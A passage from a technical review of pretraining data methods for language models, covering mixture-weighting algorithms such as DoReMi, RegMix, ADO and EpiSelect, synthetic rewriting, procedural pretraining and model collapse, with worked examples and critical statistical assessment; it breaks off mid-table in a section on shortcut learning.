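In DoReMi, Xie and colleagues used proxy models with 280 million parameters to set the data weights for a model with 8 billion. DoReMi raised the share of PileCC, the Pile's general web text, from 11% to 61% and cut arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. Average accuracy on five tasks rose by 6.5 points over the Pile's default weights, and finding the new weights took only 8% of the compute used to train the large model. The loss also fell on all 22 sources, including those that had lost most of their weight, so training on some sources must have helped with others.

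Later results were less favourable to DoReMi. With a 1-billion-parameter proxy, the procedure favoured a different web source, OpenWebText2, and the resulting 8-billion-parameter model was worse than the one based on the smaller proxy. The Pile's default weights were also a weak baseline. *Adaptive Data Optimization* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that a 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 58.5% on seven benchmarks with natural weights and 57.5% with DoReMi's. The DoReMi weights came from earlier work with the same tokeniser, so running the procedure afresh might have done better.

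### Predicting scores from many small runs

A team with development tasks can optimise the data mixture for them directly. It trains many small models on random mixtures, fits a formula that predicts the models' results on those tasks from the mixture weights, and searches for the mixture with the best predicted results.

Liu and colleagues did this with 512 tiny models to predict loss on PileCC. The predictions ranked 64 new mixtures in nearly the same order as full runs of 1-billion-parameter models, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Finding a mixture took about a tenth of the compute DoReMi needed.

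RegMix also tested out-of-distribution generalisation by removing PileCC from the training data and looking for the mixture of the other sources that gave the lowest loss on PileCC. Its mixture beat the alternatives, so regression can identify which sources help with one that is missing from training. The method still needs a sample of the missing text to measure the loss on, so it only works when the target is known.

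Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, compared the many versions of this method while developing the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models. The formula that worked best was

predicted loss on task i = cᵢ + exp(Σ Aᵢⱼ wⱼ), summed over all sources j

where wⱼ is the weight of source j, and a lower Aᵢⱼ means that source j is more useful for task i. Fitting a separate formula for each task and averaging the predictions worked better than fitting one formula to the average.

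About 3(m + 1) trial runs were enough for m sources. Trial models with at least 15 million parameters ranked mixtures well (their rank correlation with 1-billion-parameter models was at least 0.89), but those with 1 million did not (0.73). Chen and colleagues found from RegMix's public code that its trial models had closer to 15 million parameters, not the supposed 1 million that seemed to contradict this result.

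The mixture with the best predicted score was not the best in practice. Small errors in the formula can make an extreme mixture look excellent, so Chen and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from natural weights, which improved the final models. They also limited repetition. If source j has Nⱼ tokens, the run uses R tokens and the team allows at most k passes, then

wⱼ ≤ kNⱼ/R

For example, a source with 20 billion tokens can make up at most 8% of a 1-trillion-token run if the limit is four passes.

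Teams add and revise sources throughout development, and repeating all the trial runs each time would waste compute. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the old sources in fixed proportion to one another and fitted only their combined weight and the weights of the new sources. If a team adds two sources to an existing 20, it fits three weights instead of 22, which under the rule above requires 12 trial runs instead of 69. Over five such updates, ending with 64 sources and topics, this method took 74% fewer trial runs than starting again each time and kept 95% of the benefit. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture did 11.6% better than one trained with natural weights, measured in bits per byte on the correct answers to 52 tasks.

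However, the 11.6% was measured on development tasks, the same ones that guided the choice of mixture. Apple's experiments with BETR showed that selecting data for one set of benchmarks can lower scores on another. Regression on benchmark scores carries the same risk, even though it adjusts only a few dozen numbers.

Other work reduces the number or size of the runs. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures* (2025) trains one small model per source and combines their predictions to approximate a model trained on any given mixture. Adding these approximations to a linear regression raised its rank correlation from 0.65 to 0.95. In *Data Mixing Laws*, Ye and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from small models and short runs to larger models and longer runs. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on their mixture did about as well as one trained on the default mixture for 48% more steps.

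### A full pipeline: Marin's Datakit

The open-source Marin project applies regression to a corpus of realistic size. Its Datakit pipeline, which Held described in September 2026, starts with 152 open datasets. Most of the text comes from a few large organisations, and many of the datasets share material from Common Crawl.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Collect | 18.71 billion documents, 25.25 trillion tokens |
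| Deduplicate | removes 2.33 billion documents, 2.13 trillion tokens |
| Remove benchmark questions | removes 13.66 billion tokens |
| Sort | 40 topics × 5 quality bands = 200 buckets |
| Set the weights | just over 1,000 small trial runs and a regression |

The counts imply that Datakit's deduplication removed 12% of the documents and 8% of the tokens, leaving about 23.1 trillion tokens. A caption in Held's post says that Datakit "removes most tokens during deduplication", which sounds as if less than half the corpus survived. The caption may only mean that deduplication accounts for most of the tokens that Datakit removes, which is true, since the search for benchmark questions removed less than a hundredth as many.

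That search discards a whole document for one exact 13-word match, but paraphrased questions may still affect the scores that the regression predicts.

An embedding model assigns each document to a topic, and a separate classifier assigns it to a quality band. The band limits differ between code, prose and mathematics, so equations are not judged by the same standard as essays. The 200 buckets replace a strict quality filter, so a low-quality bucket stays in the pool, and the regression can give it a small share if the trial runs suggest that it helps. Held argues that some messy text is useful because a model will encounter plenty of it in use. Using buckets is a sensible way to keep unusual material. However, Mohri and colleagues found that filtering helps small models much more than large ones, so a regression on small models will probably give messy text too little weight for a large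 run.

A thousand runs for 200 buckets is about five per bucket, more than the three that Chen and colleagues recommend. But they tested their rule with at most 24 sources, and the right number may differ for 200.

### ADO: following each source's loss

ADO needs no trial runs or benchmarks. While the main model trains, it fits a curve to the loss on each source k:

L̂ₖ(n) = εₖ + βₖ n^(−αₖ)

Here n is the number of training examples so far, εₖ is the level towards which the loss is falling, and αₖ is how quickly it approaches that level. The expected fall in loss from one more example is then αₖ(L̂ₖ − εₖ)/n. A source scores well if the model still has a lot to learn from it and is learning quickly. ODM, an earlier method, simply favoured sources with a high loss. It therefore neglected code, whose loss is low even when there is more to learn, and ended with a loss of 1.54 on GitHub, compared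 with 1.40 for ADO.

ADO's preferred weight for source k is

ρₖ ∝ μₖ √hₖ αₖ (L̂ₖ − εₖ)/n

where μₖ is its natural weight and hₖ is the average of its recent weights. The factor √hₖ is there because the loss on a source can fall even when the model has hardly trained on it. In that case, other sources probably deserve the credit. The weight that ADO actually uses is

wₖ = 0.1 ρₖ + 0.9 × (the average of all earlier preferences)

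with a minimum of 1% per source. Jiang and colleagues refitted the curves every 1,000 steps, which added about 0.4% to the training time.

As an example, take one update with two sources.

| | Web text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Natural weight, also the recent weight | 64% | 36% |
| Current loss | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Estimated final level, ε | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Speed, α | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| α × (loss − ε) | 0.15 | 0.10 |

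Since n is the same for both sources, it cancels out. Web text gets 0.64 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.0768 and code gets 0.36 × 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.0216, so ADO's preference distribution is 78% web text and 22% code. If its earlier preference distributions averaged 64% web text, the new weight for web text is 0.1 × 78% + 0.9 × 64% = 65.4%.

The formula favours large sources because a source's size affects both μ and h. Even if the model were learning the two sources equally fast, ADO's preferred share for web text would be about 70%, which is more than web text's natural share.

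Among models with 124 million parameters trained on the Pile, ADO averaged 47.0% on seven benchmarks, compared with 46.3% for natural weights. With 1.3 billion parameters, the averages were 59.0% and 58.5%. Jiang and colleagues gave no error bars for these small gains. ADO's loss was slightly higher than that of natural weights on the Pile's validation text, but lower on SlimPajama and FineWeb, which are more heavily filtered.

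Finzi and colleagues found that ADO raised epiplexity in the 1.3-billion-parameter runs. They had expected this, since training on sources whose loss is falling fast tends to enlarge the area between the loss curve and its final value. But that area can be misleading when the mixture changes during training. If a run moves from web text to code, the average loss falls because code is easier to predict, even if the model learns nothing. The full prequential formula avoids this problem by using the finished model's loss on the same tokens.

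### EpiSelect: adding effects between sources

ADO's curves ignore how much one source helps with another. EpiSelect, which Su and colleagues published in August 2026, includes this in the curve for each source m:

L̂ₘ = εₘ + βₘ (Σₖ γₘₖ nₖ)^(−αₘ)

Here nₖ is the number of tokens seen so far from source k, and γₘₖ is how much each of them counts towards learning source m. For each m, the γ values add up to 1. EpiSelect then predicts how much one more token from source k would raise the total epiplexity:

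gₖ = Σₘ nₘ αₘ γₘₖ (L̂ₘ − εₘ) / (Σᵢ γₘᵢ nᵢ)

The factor nₘ appears because the method estimates epiplexity as the area between the loss curve and the current loss. When the current loss falls slightly, the gap grows for every token the model has already seen. The new weights are

wₖ ∝ exp(gₖ/τ)

where a low τ concentrates training on the source with the largest gain and a high τ makes the weights more equal.

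Suppose the model in the example has seen 6.4 billion tokens of web text and 3.6 billion of code. For learning web text, web tokens count 0.9 and code tokens 0.1. For learning code, code tokens count 0.8 and web tokens 0.2. The sums in the denominators are 6.12 billion for web text and 4.16 billion for code, so the gains are

g(web) = 6.4 × 0.15 × 0.9/6.12 + 3.6 × 0.10 × 0.2/4.16 ≈ 0.158

g(code) = 6.4 × 0.15 × 0.1/6.12 + 3.6 × 0.10 × 0.8/4.16 ≈ 0.085

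Su and colleagues used τ = 1, which gives weights of 52% for web text and 48% for code, whereas τ = 0.05 would give 81% and 19%. The full algorithm also averages the new weights with earlier ones, much as ADO does.

Unless the gains in a real run are much larger than those in the example, EpiSelect with τ = 1 gives every source a similar weight, whatever the curves predict. Su and colleagues compared EpiSelect with natural weights and ADO but not with equal weights, so some of its advantage may come from spreading training more evenly. The smallest of their 30 sources hold only a few million tokens, so equal weights would also repeat them about 100 times, and the prequential estimate is unreliable on repeated data.

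### Which gains exceed the noise

Su and colleagues trained models on 15.7 billion tokens from the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. They limited the six largest sources to about 2 billion tokens each so that no source would dominate. The table shows average accuracy on ten benchmarks, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

| Weights | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
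|---|---|---|
| Natural | 38.7 ± 0.5 | 42.2 ± 0.2 |
| ADO | 39.4 ± 0.2 | 42.8 ± 0.2 |
| EpiSelect | 39.5 ± 0.3 | 43.3 ± 0.1 |

With three seeds per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods' averages is √((s₁² + s₂²)/3), where s₁ and s₂ are the methods' standard deviations across seeds. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the difference should be about three standard errors, rather than the usual two, before anyone relies on it.

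| Gap | 124 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| ADO over natural | 0.7 points (2.3 standard errors) | 0.6 (3.7) |
| EpiSelect over natural | 0.8 (2.4) | 1.1 (8.5) |
| EpiSelect over ADO | 0.1 (0.5) | 0.5 (3.9) |

All three gaps exceed the noise at the larger model size, but none does at the smaller. At 1.3 billion parameters, EpiSelect beat natural weights on all ten benchmarks, which is good evidence that the gain is real. Its lead over ADO is less convincing, because about two fifths of it comes from BBQ, a three-option test of social bias on which guessing would score 33.3%, EpiSelect scored 33.4% and ADO scored 31.5%.

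The ADO baseline may also differ from the original, because Su and colleagues write its formula with each source's own token count in place of n. These counts don't cancel out as n does, so small sources get more weight.

EpiSelect's data had the highest estimated epiplexity of the three at 124 million parameters, the size at which its scores were no better than ADO's. The fitted γ values at the end of training suggested that, for most sources, training on a source mainly helps the model with that same source. There were a few strong effects between sources, often in only one direction.

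### When one source beats the mixture

Su and colleagues first tested mixing methods on the Pile but then stopped using it for this purpose. They used the version without copyrighted material, in which PileCC supplies 41% of the tokens. The methods scored about the same, and the differences depended on how much PileCC each had used. A model trained on PileCC alone outperformed one trained with the mixing method ADO.

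Liu and colleagues had found something similar in 2024. Their 1-billion-parameter models averaged 45.1% with the Pile's original weights, 46.8% with either DoReMi's weights or PileCC alone, and 47.3% with RegMix's weights. Training on PileCC alone therefore matched DoReMi without any search for weights.

This makes much of the earlier evidence hard to interpret. On the Pile, a mixing method can beat the default weights just by giving more weight to PileCC, the big web source, and DoReMi gave it 61% of the training data. ADO tends to give large sources more weight, which may have helped it in the same way. Finzi and colleagues' comparison also used the Pile, so ADO's higher epiplexity and better scores could both come from using more web text.

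Mixing can still be useful despite this result, because these benchmarks favour web text and a model trained only on PileCC would surely do worse on Python. But a new mixing method should outperform training on each large source alone, as well as mixing with natural and equal weights, and the tests should include tasks for which web text is poor training data.

### Changing the mixture late in training

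A team can also change the proportions partway through training. Suppose a run of 1 trillion tokens will include 20 billion tokens of mathematics. The mathematics could make up 2% of the data throughout, or 20% of the last 100 billion tokens. Saving it for the end gives the model less time to forget it, but anything the model learns from it will come too late to help it learn from the earlier text.

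The most direct recent evidence for changing the mixture during training is *RegMix-D*, published in June 2026. It predicts the best mixture for each stage of training from the whole loss curve of each trial run, whereas RegMix uses only the final loss. Models trained on the changing mixture did better on 13 tasks than models trained on the fixed mixtures from RegMix and DoReMi. However, a schedule can also change the total amount of each source. Testing the effect of timing alone would require comparing the schedule with a constant mixture that has the same totals.

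Earlier evidence on scheduling data during training is mixed. Jiang and colleagues searched for the best order of examples for very small models and found orders that clearly beat random ones, even with new initial parameters. Good schedules therefore exist, but they may be hard to find, since the search took far more compute than the training. For DoReMi, however, Xie and colleagues reported that constant, averaged weights worked better than changing ones.

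The best schedule may also depend on model size, so one that suits a small model may not suit a larger one. In ADO's runs on the Pile, the share of GitHub code started high and then declined for the 124-million-parameter model, but for the 1.3-billion-parameter model it dropped quickly at first and rose again towards the end.

A late change to the mixture can also cause forgetting. If a pretrained model continues training with too large a share of a new source, its loss on the original data may rise. Ye and colleagues found that their formulas accurately predicted this critical share, so a team can estimate in advance how much of the old mixture to keep.

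Testing a late change to the mixture takes fairly little compute, because the team can save a checkpoint before the change and continue training from it twice, once with the old mixture and once with the new. Both runs should use the same number of tokens and the same learning rates. The held-out tasks should differ from the new data in format as well as subject, since a final phase full of questions and answers could raise quiz scores just by teaching the model the format.

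## Rewriting and generating training data

Besides changing the mixture of text it already has, a team can make new training data by rewriting existing documents or by generating examples with a program or a model. This can help a language model even though the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, says that processing data cannot add information. The theorem assumes an observer with unlimited computing time, which language models do not have.

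### The data processing inequality

Let W be something a model should learn about, X a dataset that carries information about W, and Y a new dataset made from X alone. The inequality states that

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Summarising, translating or rephrasing X may lose information about W but can never add any. Random choices along the way don't help, provided they are unrelated to W.

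Mutual information counts everything an observer could work out from the data, however long it takes. The number 3,599 determines its prime factors, so the equation 3,599 = 59 × 61 adds no information in this sense. But somebody who cannot factorise 3,599 still learns something from the equation. A model also has a limited number of operations for each token, so a worked derivation can teach it something it could not have derived from the premises.

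Finzi and colleagues proved that time-bounded entropy, the part of a dataset that a learner with limited compute cannot predict, does not obey a similar rule. The pseudorandom generators described earlier are deterministic, yet they turn a few random bits into many bits of time-bounded entropy. This apparent randomness is useless for training. The researchers ran experiments to test whether computation can also create learnable structure.

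The inequality is also less restrictive than it looks when a large model rewrites a small dataset. The rewritten text also depends on the large model's training data, so the limit is the information in the dataset and the model together. A student trained on the rewritten text may improve simply because some of the large model's knowledge has passed to it.

### Three rules for a row of cells

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that a fixed rule updates all at once. A cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like after 48 updates, using a dataset of 100 million tokens for each of three rules. In the table, OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is.

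| Rule | New value of a cell | Training loss | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | opposite of left | falls to its minimum almost at once | trivial |
| 30 | left XOR (centre OR right) | makes no progress | random |
| 54 | centre XOR (left OR right) | falls slowly and keeps falling | partly random, much structure |

Rule 15 is easy because each update only shifts the row one place and flips every value. After 48 updates the flips cancel out, so if the row's ends are joined, the result is the original row shifted 48 places. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a model can learn to recognise these without simulating every update.

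Rules 30 and 54 have the same formula with two cells swapped and take the same compute to run, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. An observer with unlimited time would find all three datasets equally predictable, since the first row fully determines the last.

Finzi and colleagues suggest generating data with functions that have no simple and fast inverse. This correctly excludes the cellular automaton rule 15, which has one. But the advice is incomplete, because rule 30 is widely believed to be hard to reverse and still produced only noise. A team would still have to train a small model on the output to see whether it contains anything learnable.

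### Chess games written backwards

Reordering a dataset can change what a model learns from it, even though the information stays the same. Finzi and colleagues tested this by training transformers on chess games from the website Lichess, using the two formats described earlier. One format put the moves before the final position, and the other put the final position first.

The board-first games were harder to predict and had higher epiplexity (learnable structure). The difference disappeared at small compute budgets, presumably because the models had learned only surface patterns that both formats share.

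They then fine-tuned the models on two new tasks. On chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best next move, the two formats led to about the same accuracy. On position evaluation, where it has to judge how far ahead one side is in hundredths of a pawn, the board-first model was significantly more accurate. Choosing between the formats by training loss would therefore have led to the worse one for position evaluation.

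Finzi and colleagues think the board-first model did better because inferring the moves forced it to represent positions in more detail. It may also have been better at reading the evaluation task, which describes positions in the same notation as the training records. The board-first model had practised using this notation to predict what came next, whereas the moves-first model had only produced it at the end of a game. Training a third model on records that give a position and then the moves played from it could separate the two explanations, because this model would practise reading the notation without having to infer the moves that led to the position.

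Removing information can also give a model more to learn. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols from a random table of transition probabilities and put the table at the start of each example. When they hid part of the table, the model had to use the probabilities it was given and estimate the rest from the sequence. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was. An exercise that leaves out some steps might similarly teach more than a fully worked one.

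### Rewriting web pages

Most teams that rewrite web text prompt an instruction-tuned model to restate each document in a chosen form, such as an encyclopaedia article or a list of questions and answers. They may remove obvious failures before training a new model on the rewritten documents, usually mixed with ordinary web text. Rewriting deliberately changes the style of web pages and can produce many versions of the same page, whereas generative curation, described earlier, uses a language model mainly to extract and clean pages.

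*Rephrasing the Web* (Maini et al., 2024) introduced the method and tested it on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. With the same training compute, adding rewritten text improved perplexity by more than 10% on average across parts of the Pile and raised accuracy on 13 question-answering tasks by more than 2%. Maini and colleagues attributed the gains partly to higher quality and partly to a variety of styles that "closely reflects downstream evaluation style", which is the familiar problem of training data resembling the tests.

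In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared rewriting prompts under fixed conditions. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks. A 1-billion-parameter model rewrote text from FineWeb-HQ, a selection of educational web pages. Training on the original FineWeb-HQ gave an average score of 11.82, and training on DataComp-LM's filtered web corpus gave 13.77.

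| Rewritten as | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with solutions | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question and answer | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Step-by-step tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

All four formats beat the original text, with or without mixing. Plainer rewrites gained less, such as a Wikipedia-style paraphrase, which scored 13.14 when mixed with the original. The researchers estimated that scores vary by 0.2 to 0.5 points between seeds, so most of these gains are real, but the difference between the two mathematics scores could be due to chance.

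Much of the improvement came from tests that resemble the rewritten text. With a better rewriting model, the table format scored 18.7 points higher than the DataComp-LM corpus on SQuAD, a reading test. That gain alone added about 1.6 points to the overall average, compared with an average lead of 2.8 points across the four formats. Scores on two common-sense tests, HellaSwag and PIQA, were lower than with ordinary web text. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing data quality with resemblance to the benchmarks.

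Beyond a certain size, larger rewriting models did not produce better training data. In the mathematics format, data rewritten by the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model gave a score of 14.76, compared with 15.31 for data from the 1-billion-parameter version. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from a data-curation company, also reports that the rewriting model's quality does not predict the quality of the data.

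One reason may be that models that follow instructions closely write repetitive text. Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 mathematics problems from each of two models of the same size. Qwen 3 followed the instructions every time, while SmolLM2 supplied a complete solution in only 68% of cases. But 115 of Qwen's outputs began with identical text, whereas SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. Models trained on SmolLM2's data performed better. Variety may not be the whole explanation, because the two models differ in other ways, including that SmolLM2's fine-tuning included rewriting exercises.

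### How much rewritten text to use

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. They compared unfiltered Common Crawl pages with two kinds of rewritten page and with "textbooks" that a model wrote from keywords or outlines. They measured loss on held-out text, mostly from the Pile.

Rewritten text alone was no better than the web pages. But at large data budgets, a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Some of that speed-up probably comes from cleaning, because the baseline was unfiltered and rewriting removes junk. A comparison with well-filtered pages would show how much rewriting adds to filtering.

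The best share of rewritten text was usually around 30%, though this figure is rough because the detailed search tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between. Niklaus and colleagues found the best results at 60–80%. The two studies used different prompts, source text and models, but the choice of measure is probably the main reason their results differ. A model that assigns too much probability to quiz-style text has a higher loss on natural text, but it can score better on benchmarks. A team that doesn't know its future tasks would be safer nearer 30%, especially if users will write in ordinary prose.

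Textbooks were less useful in Kang's experiments. Training on them alone led to notably higher loss than training on web text. A mixture with one third textbooks led to lower loss than web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds did not. Rewriting may preserve more of the source's variety than writing from an outline does, which would explain these results.

Training on many rewritten versions of the same document can help when real text is scarce, but each new version helps less. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite each of 164,000 web documents (200 million tokens in total) up to 32 times. They tuned the number of epochs and the data mixture separately for each number of versions. With 32 versions, the loss of a 300-million-parameter model on ordinary web text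 fell from 3.55 to 3.41, and more versions appeared unlikely to help much.

The baseline would have needed 1.48 times as much real text, or about 96 million extra tokens, to reach the same loss. The 32 rewritten versions of each document averaged 708 tokens and came to 3.7 billion tokens in total, so it took almost 40 rewritten tokens to replace one new real token. This can still be worthwhile when no more real text exists.

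Using the same rewrites, Kim and colleagues joined all versions of a document into one long "megadocument", which raised the figure from 1.48 to 1.64. Inserting explanations that link each part of the original document to the next raised it to 1.80. Joined rewrites worked slightly better with the original at the end. Kim and colleagues suspect a connection with the chess experiment, because reconstructing a detailed original from vaguer paraphrases is harder than the reverse.

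The rewriting model in this study was much stronger than the student, so the rewriting model's knowledge may explain part of the gain. Kim and colleagues found that a student five times larger benefited more, whereas they would expect it to benefit less if the rewrites helped only weak students. They also cite earlier work in which Llama 3.1 8B improved at a factual task after training on its own rewrites of the source documents. That is better evidence that rewriting can help without a stronger teacher, though only for one task.

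### Training first on data without language

Some researchers train a model on non-language data, generated by simple programs, before ordinary pretraining, hoping it will learn general skills such as tracking a state or copying a pattern. Such data is unlimited and free of test questions. If it helped with language, that would be good evidence that the two share structure.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) generates data with cellular automata whose update rule is a small neural network, and selects the automata by the complexity of their patterns. Training on this data before language text lowered the model's later perplexity on language and helped the model learn faster. The data also worked better as a first stage than web text or the educational pages of FineWeb-Edu. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports gains in language, code and informal mathematics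 from several kinds of program-generated data, and these gains persisted after fine-tuning.

Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (September 2026). Training first on music, artificial grammars or cellular automata lowered the later loss on language compared with starting from random parameters. The parameters also moved less during language training, which suggests that the first stage gave the model a better starting point. But scores on linguistic tests did not consistently improve with the lower loss, and extra language data was more efficient than any of the non-linguistic data.

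The last finding conflicts with the claim that automata make a better first stage than web text. The details of the automata may matter, as the results for rules 30 and 54 show, so a carefully selected set might do better than a general one. For now, procedural data looks like a reasonable supplement when language data is scarce. Veitsman and colleagues give a good reason to test it on tasks as well as loss, since the main hope is that such data teaches skills that transfer.

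### EpiGen and two simpler rewards

The programs above produce the same data whatever the student has already learned. EpiGen, which Su and colleagues published in August 2026 together with EpiSelect, trains a generator to write text from which one particular learner still has something to learn. The generator and the learner both start as copies of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model with 117 million parameters. Each round works as follows:

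1. The generator writes 32 passages of 512 tokens, which join a buffer of everything it has written so far.
2. The program measures the learner's loss on the new passages and a random sample from the buffer.
3. The learner takes ten training steps on the new passages only.
4. The program measures the loss on the same text again. The fall in loss is the generator's reward.
5. If the reward is above its recent average, an update makes the generator more likely to write such passages. If it is below, the update makes them less likely.

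As in EpiSelect, a fall in the learner's current loss on old text counts as a gain in epiplexity. If the loss falls from 4.10 to 4.08, for example, the reward is 0.02. The reward should be small for noise, since learning it does not help the learner predict the rest of the buffer, and for text that the learner already predicts well.

Su and colleagues compared this reward with two simpler ones. The first rewarded text with low perplexity, which led the generator to repeat itself. The second used the fall in loss on the new passages, without the buffer, and the generator's text drifted towards noise. As a third comparison, they used a frozen generator, the original GPT-2.

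They then fine-tuned each learner on seven language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. The table shows how GPT-2 scored the generated text, how often a run of four tokens repeated within a passage, and how the learners performed after fine-tuning. The ± figures are standard deviations over three seeds.

| Source of training text | Perplexity of the text | Repeated runs | Learner's perplexity on web text | GLUE average |
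|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-2) | – | – | 24.7 | 73.9 ± 1.6 |
| Frozen generator | 63.1 | 1.6% | 26.6 | 76.0 ± 0.2 |
| EpiGen | 58.2 | 0.7% | 27.4 | 76.7 ± 0.3 |
| Low-perplexity reward | 5.8 | 46.8% | 32.9 | 75.9 ± 0.3 |
| Reward without the buffer | 169.7 | 0.2% | 29.0 | 76.3 ± 0.4 |

Real web text has a perplexity of 25.4 and a repetition rate of 3.4%. EpiGen was the only trained generator whose text stayed reasonably close to these values, which is a success for the reward. However, all the synthetic text made the learner worse at predicting natural text, and EpiGen's text worsened it more than the frozen generator's did.

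EpiGen raised the GLUE average by 2.8 points, but the frozen generator raised it by 2.1 without any reward. The 0.7-point difference is about three standard errors, so it may be real. But EpiGen beat the reward without the buffer by only 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.3. If text approaching noise does almost as well, the scores are weak evidence that EpiGen's text taught the learner more useful structure.

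About four fifths of the 2.8-point gain comes from one task, CoLA, in which the model judges whether sentences are grammatical. The original GPT-2 scored 26.1 on it (standard deviation 9.5 between seeds), and EpiGen's learner scored 41.5 (standard deviation 3.2). The average on the other six tasks rose by only 0.6 points. Extra training may simply have made fine-tuning on CoLA more reliable.

The frozen generator's gain is odd because the learner starts as an exact copy of the generator. It already assigns the right probabilities to the generator's text, so at first training should not, on average, push it in any particular direction. Su and colleagues describe the GLUE results as preliminary evidence that text from a pretrained generator can help, and they note that the gain is not specific to EpiGen. Showing that the reward itself improves transfer would take more seeds and probably larger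 models.

Learners whose training text was 25% or 50% from EpiGen and otherwise real web text scored higher on GLUE than learners trained on either source alone. Putting real text in the buffer reduced the damage to perplexity, even though the learner never trained on that text and it affected only the reward. When both models started from random parameters, EpiGen had essentially no effect, so the method seems to depend on what the models had already learned from real text.

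### When models train on one another's output

Small errors can build up when each new model trains on text from the previous one, a problem known as model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to it. *Future of AI Models* (2025) explains the usual mechanism, in which a finite sample contains too few rare cases, so a model fitted to it underestimates their frequency and generates even fewer for the next model.

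Variety can shrink when each model is trained on the previous model's output. Suppose real values follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. The first model fits a bell curve to ten real values, the second fits one to ten values drawn from the first, and so on. The standard formula measures spread around the sample's own average, so with n values its estimate averages (n − 1)/n of the true variance. With ten values, each generation keeps 90% of the variance on average, so after t generations an average of 0.9ᵗ remains.

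Correcting the formula keeps the average variance over many repetitions at 1, but the variance in a typical repetition still drifts towards zero. Larger samples only slow the decline. With 1,000 values per generation, the variance falls by about 1% over ten generations.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that this set-up is unrealistic because it throws away the old data each time. In their version, the real data stays and each generation's output joins it. In the bell-curve example, the fit at generation t then multiplies the expected variance by

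1 − 1/(nt²)

Each new batch is a smaller fraction of the whole, so its errors matter less. The table shows the expected variance for ten new values per generation.

| Generation | Old data replaced | All data kept | Real share if all data is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 5 | 59% | 86% | 20% |
| 10 | 35% | 85% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 85% | 2% |

If the process continues forever, the variance settles at about 84% of its true value, even though the share of real data approaches zero. Keeping the data prevents complete collapse here, but the model remains slightly worse than one fitted to the ten real values alone.

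Researchers still disagree about collapse, partly because they define it differently. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several of the eight definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues identified in 2025. The strictest counts any increase in error over training on real data alone, so a fall from 90% to 85% would qualify. Others require rare cases to disappear, or the relationship between error and the amount of data to change. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares the error with the error from an equal amount of natural data. Fifty batches of ten real values would give an expected variance of 99.8%, so the accumulated data does noticeably worse by that standard.

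Researchers broadly agree that models collapse when they train only on synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes this collapse as inevitable, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a version of the claim for bell curves. The second paper also argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively.

Researchers disagree more about mixtures of real and synthetic data. Kang and colleagues report that Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found that as little as 1% synthetic data could cause collapse in a small model trained on simple stories. In their own larger experiments, Kang and colleagues found no such harm from rewritten web pages, but their results for synthetic textbooks roughly matched the predictions of collapse. The type of synthetic data therefore seems to matter as much as its share. This evidence covers only one generation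 of training, so it doesn't show what happens over many generations.

Keeping the real data may also be difficult. *ForTIFAI* (2025) simulates six stages in which the amounts of real and synthetic data both grow but the real share falls from 100% to 15%, and measures how long it takes for a model's performance to drop below a threshold. A developer that trains on a new web crawl may not know the real share, because real and generated pages look alike.

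The main danger of synthetic data for out-of-distribution generalisation is that rare material disappears. Suppose one document in 1,000 uses a regional dialect, and a model generates 1,000 documents with the same frequencies. There is a 37% chance that none of them uses the dialect. If that happens and those documents replace the originals, the next model cannot learn the dialect, but its average loss would hardly change. A team that adds synthetic text should therefore keep the original documents in the training set, record which text is synthetic, and test the model on rare conditions separately.

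## Using data to control which behaviour carries over to new situations

Even a large, clean and varied dataset can underspecify a model's behaviour, meaning that several rules fit the data equally well, as with Arjovsky's cows on grass. Only examples where the rules give different answers can distinguish between them, so a team that wants a particular rule to carry over has to find such examples, add them or give them more weight. The same applies to how a chatbot treats its users, although the competing rules are much harder to list.

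### Birds and backgrounds

Waterbirds is a standard test for shortcuts. Each image shows a bird cut out of a photograph and pasted onto a picture of land or water, and a model has to classify the bird as a landbird or a waterbird. In the training set, most birds appear on the matching background.

| Group | Training images | Answer from the background alone | Weight per image after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
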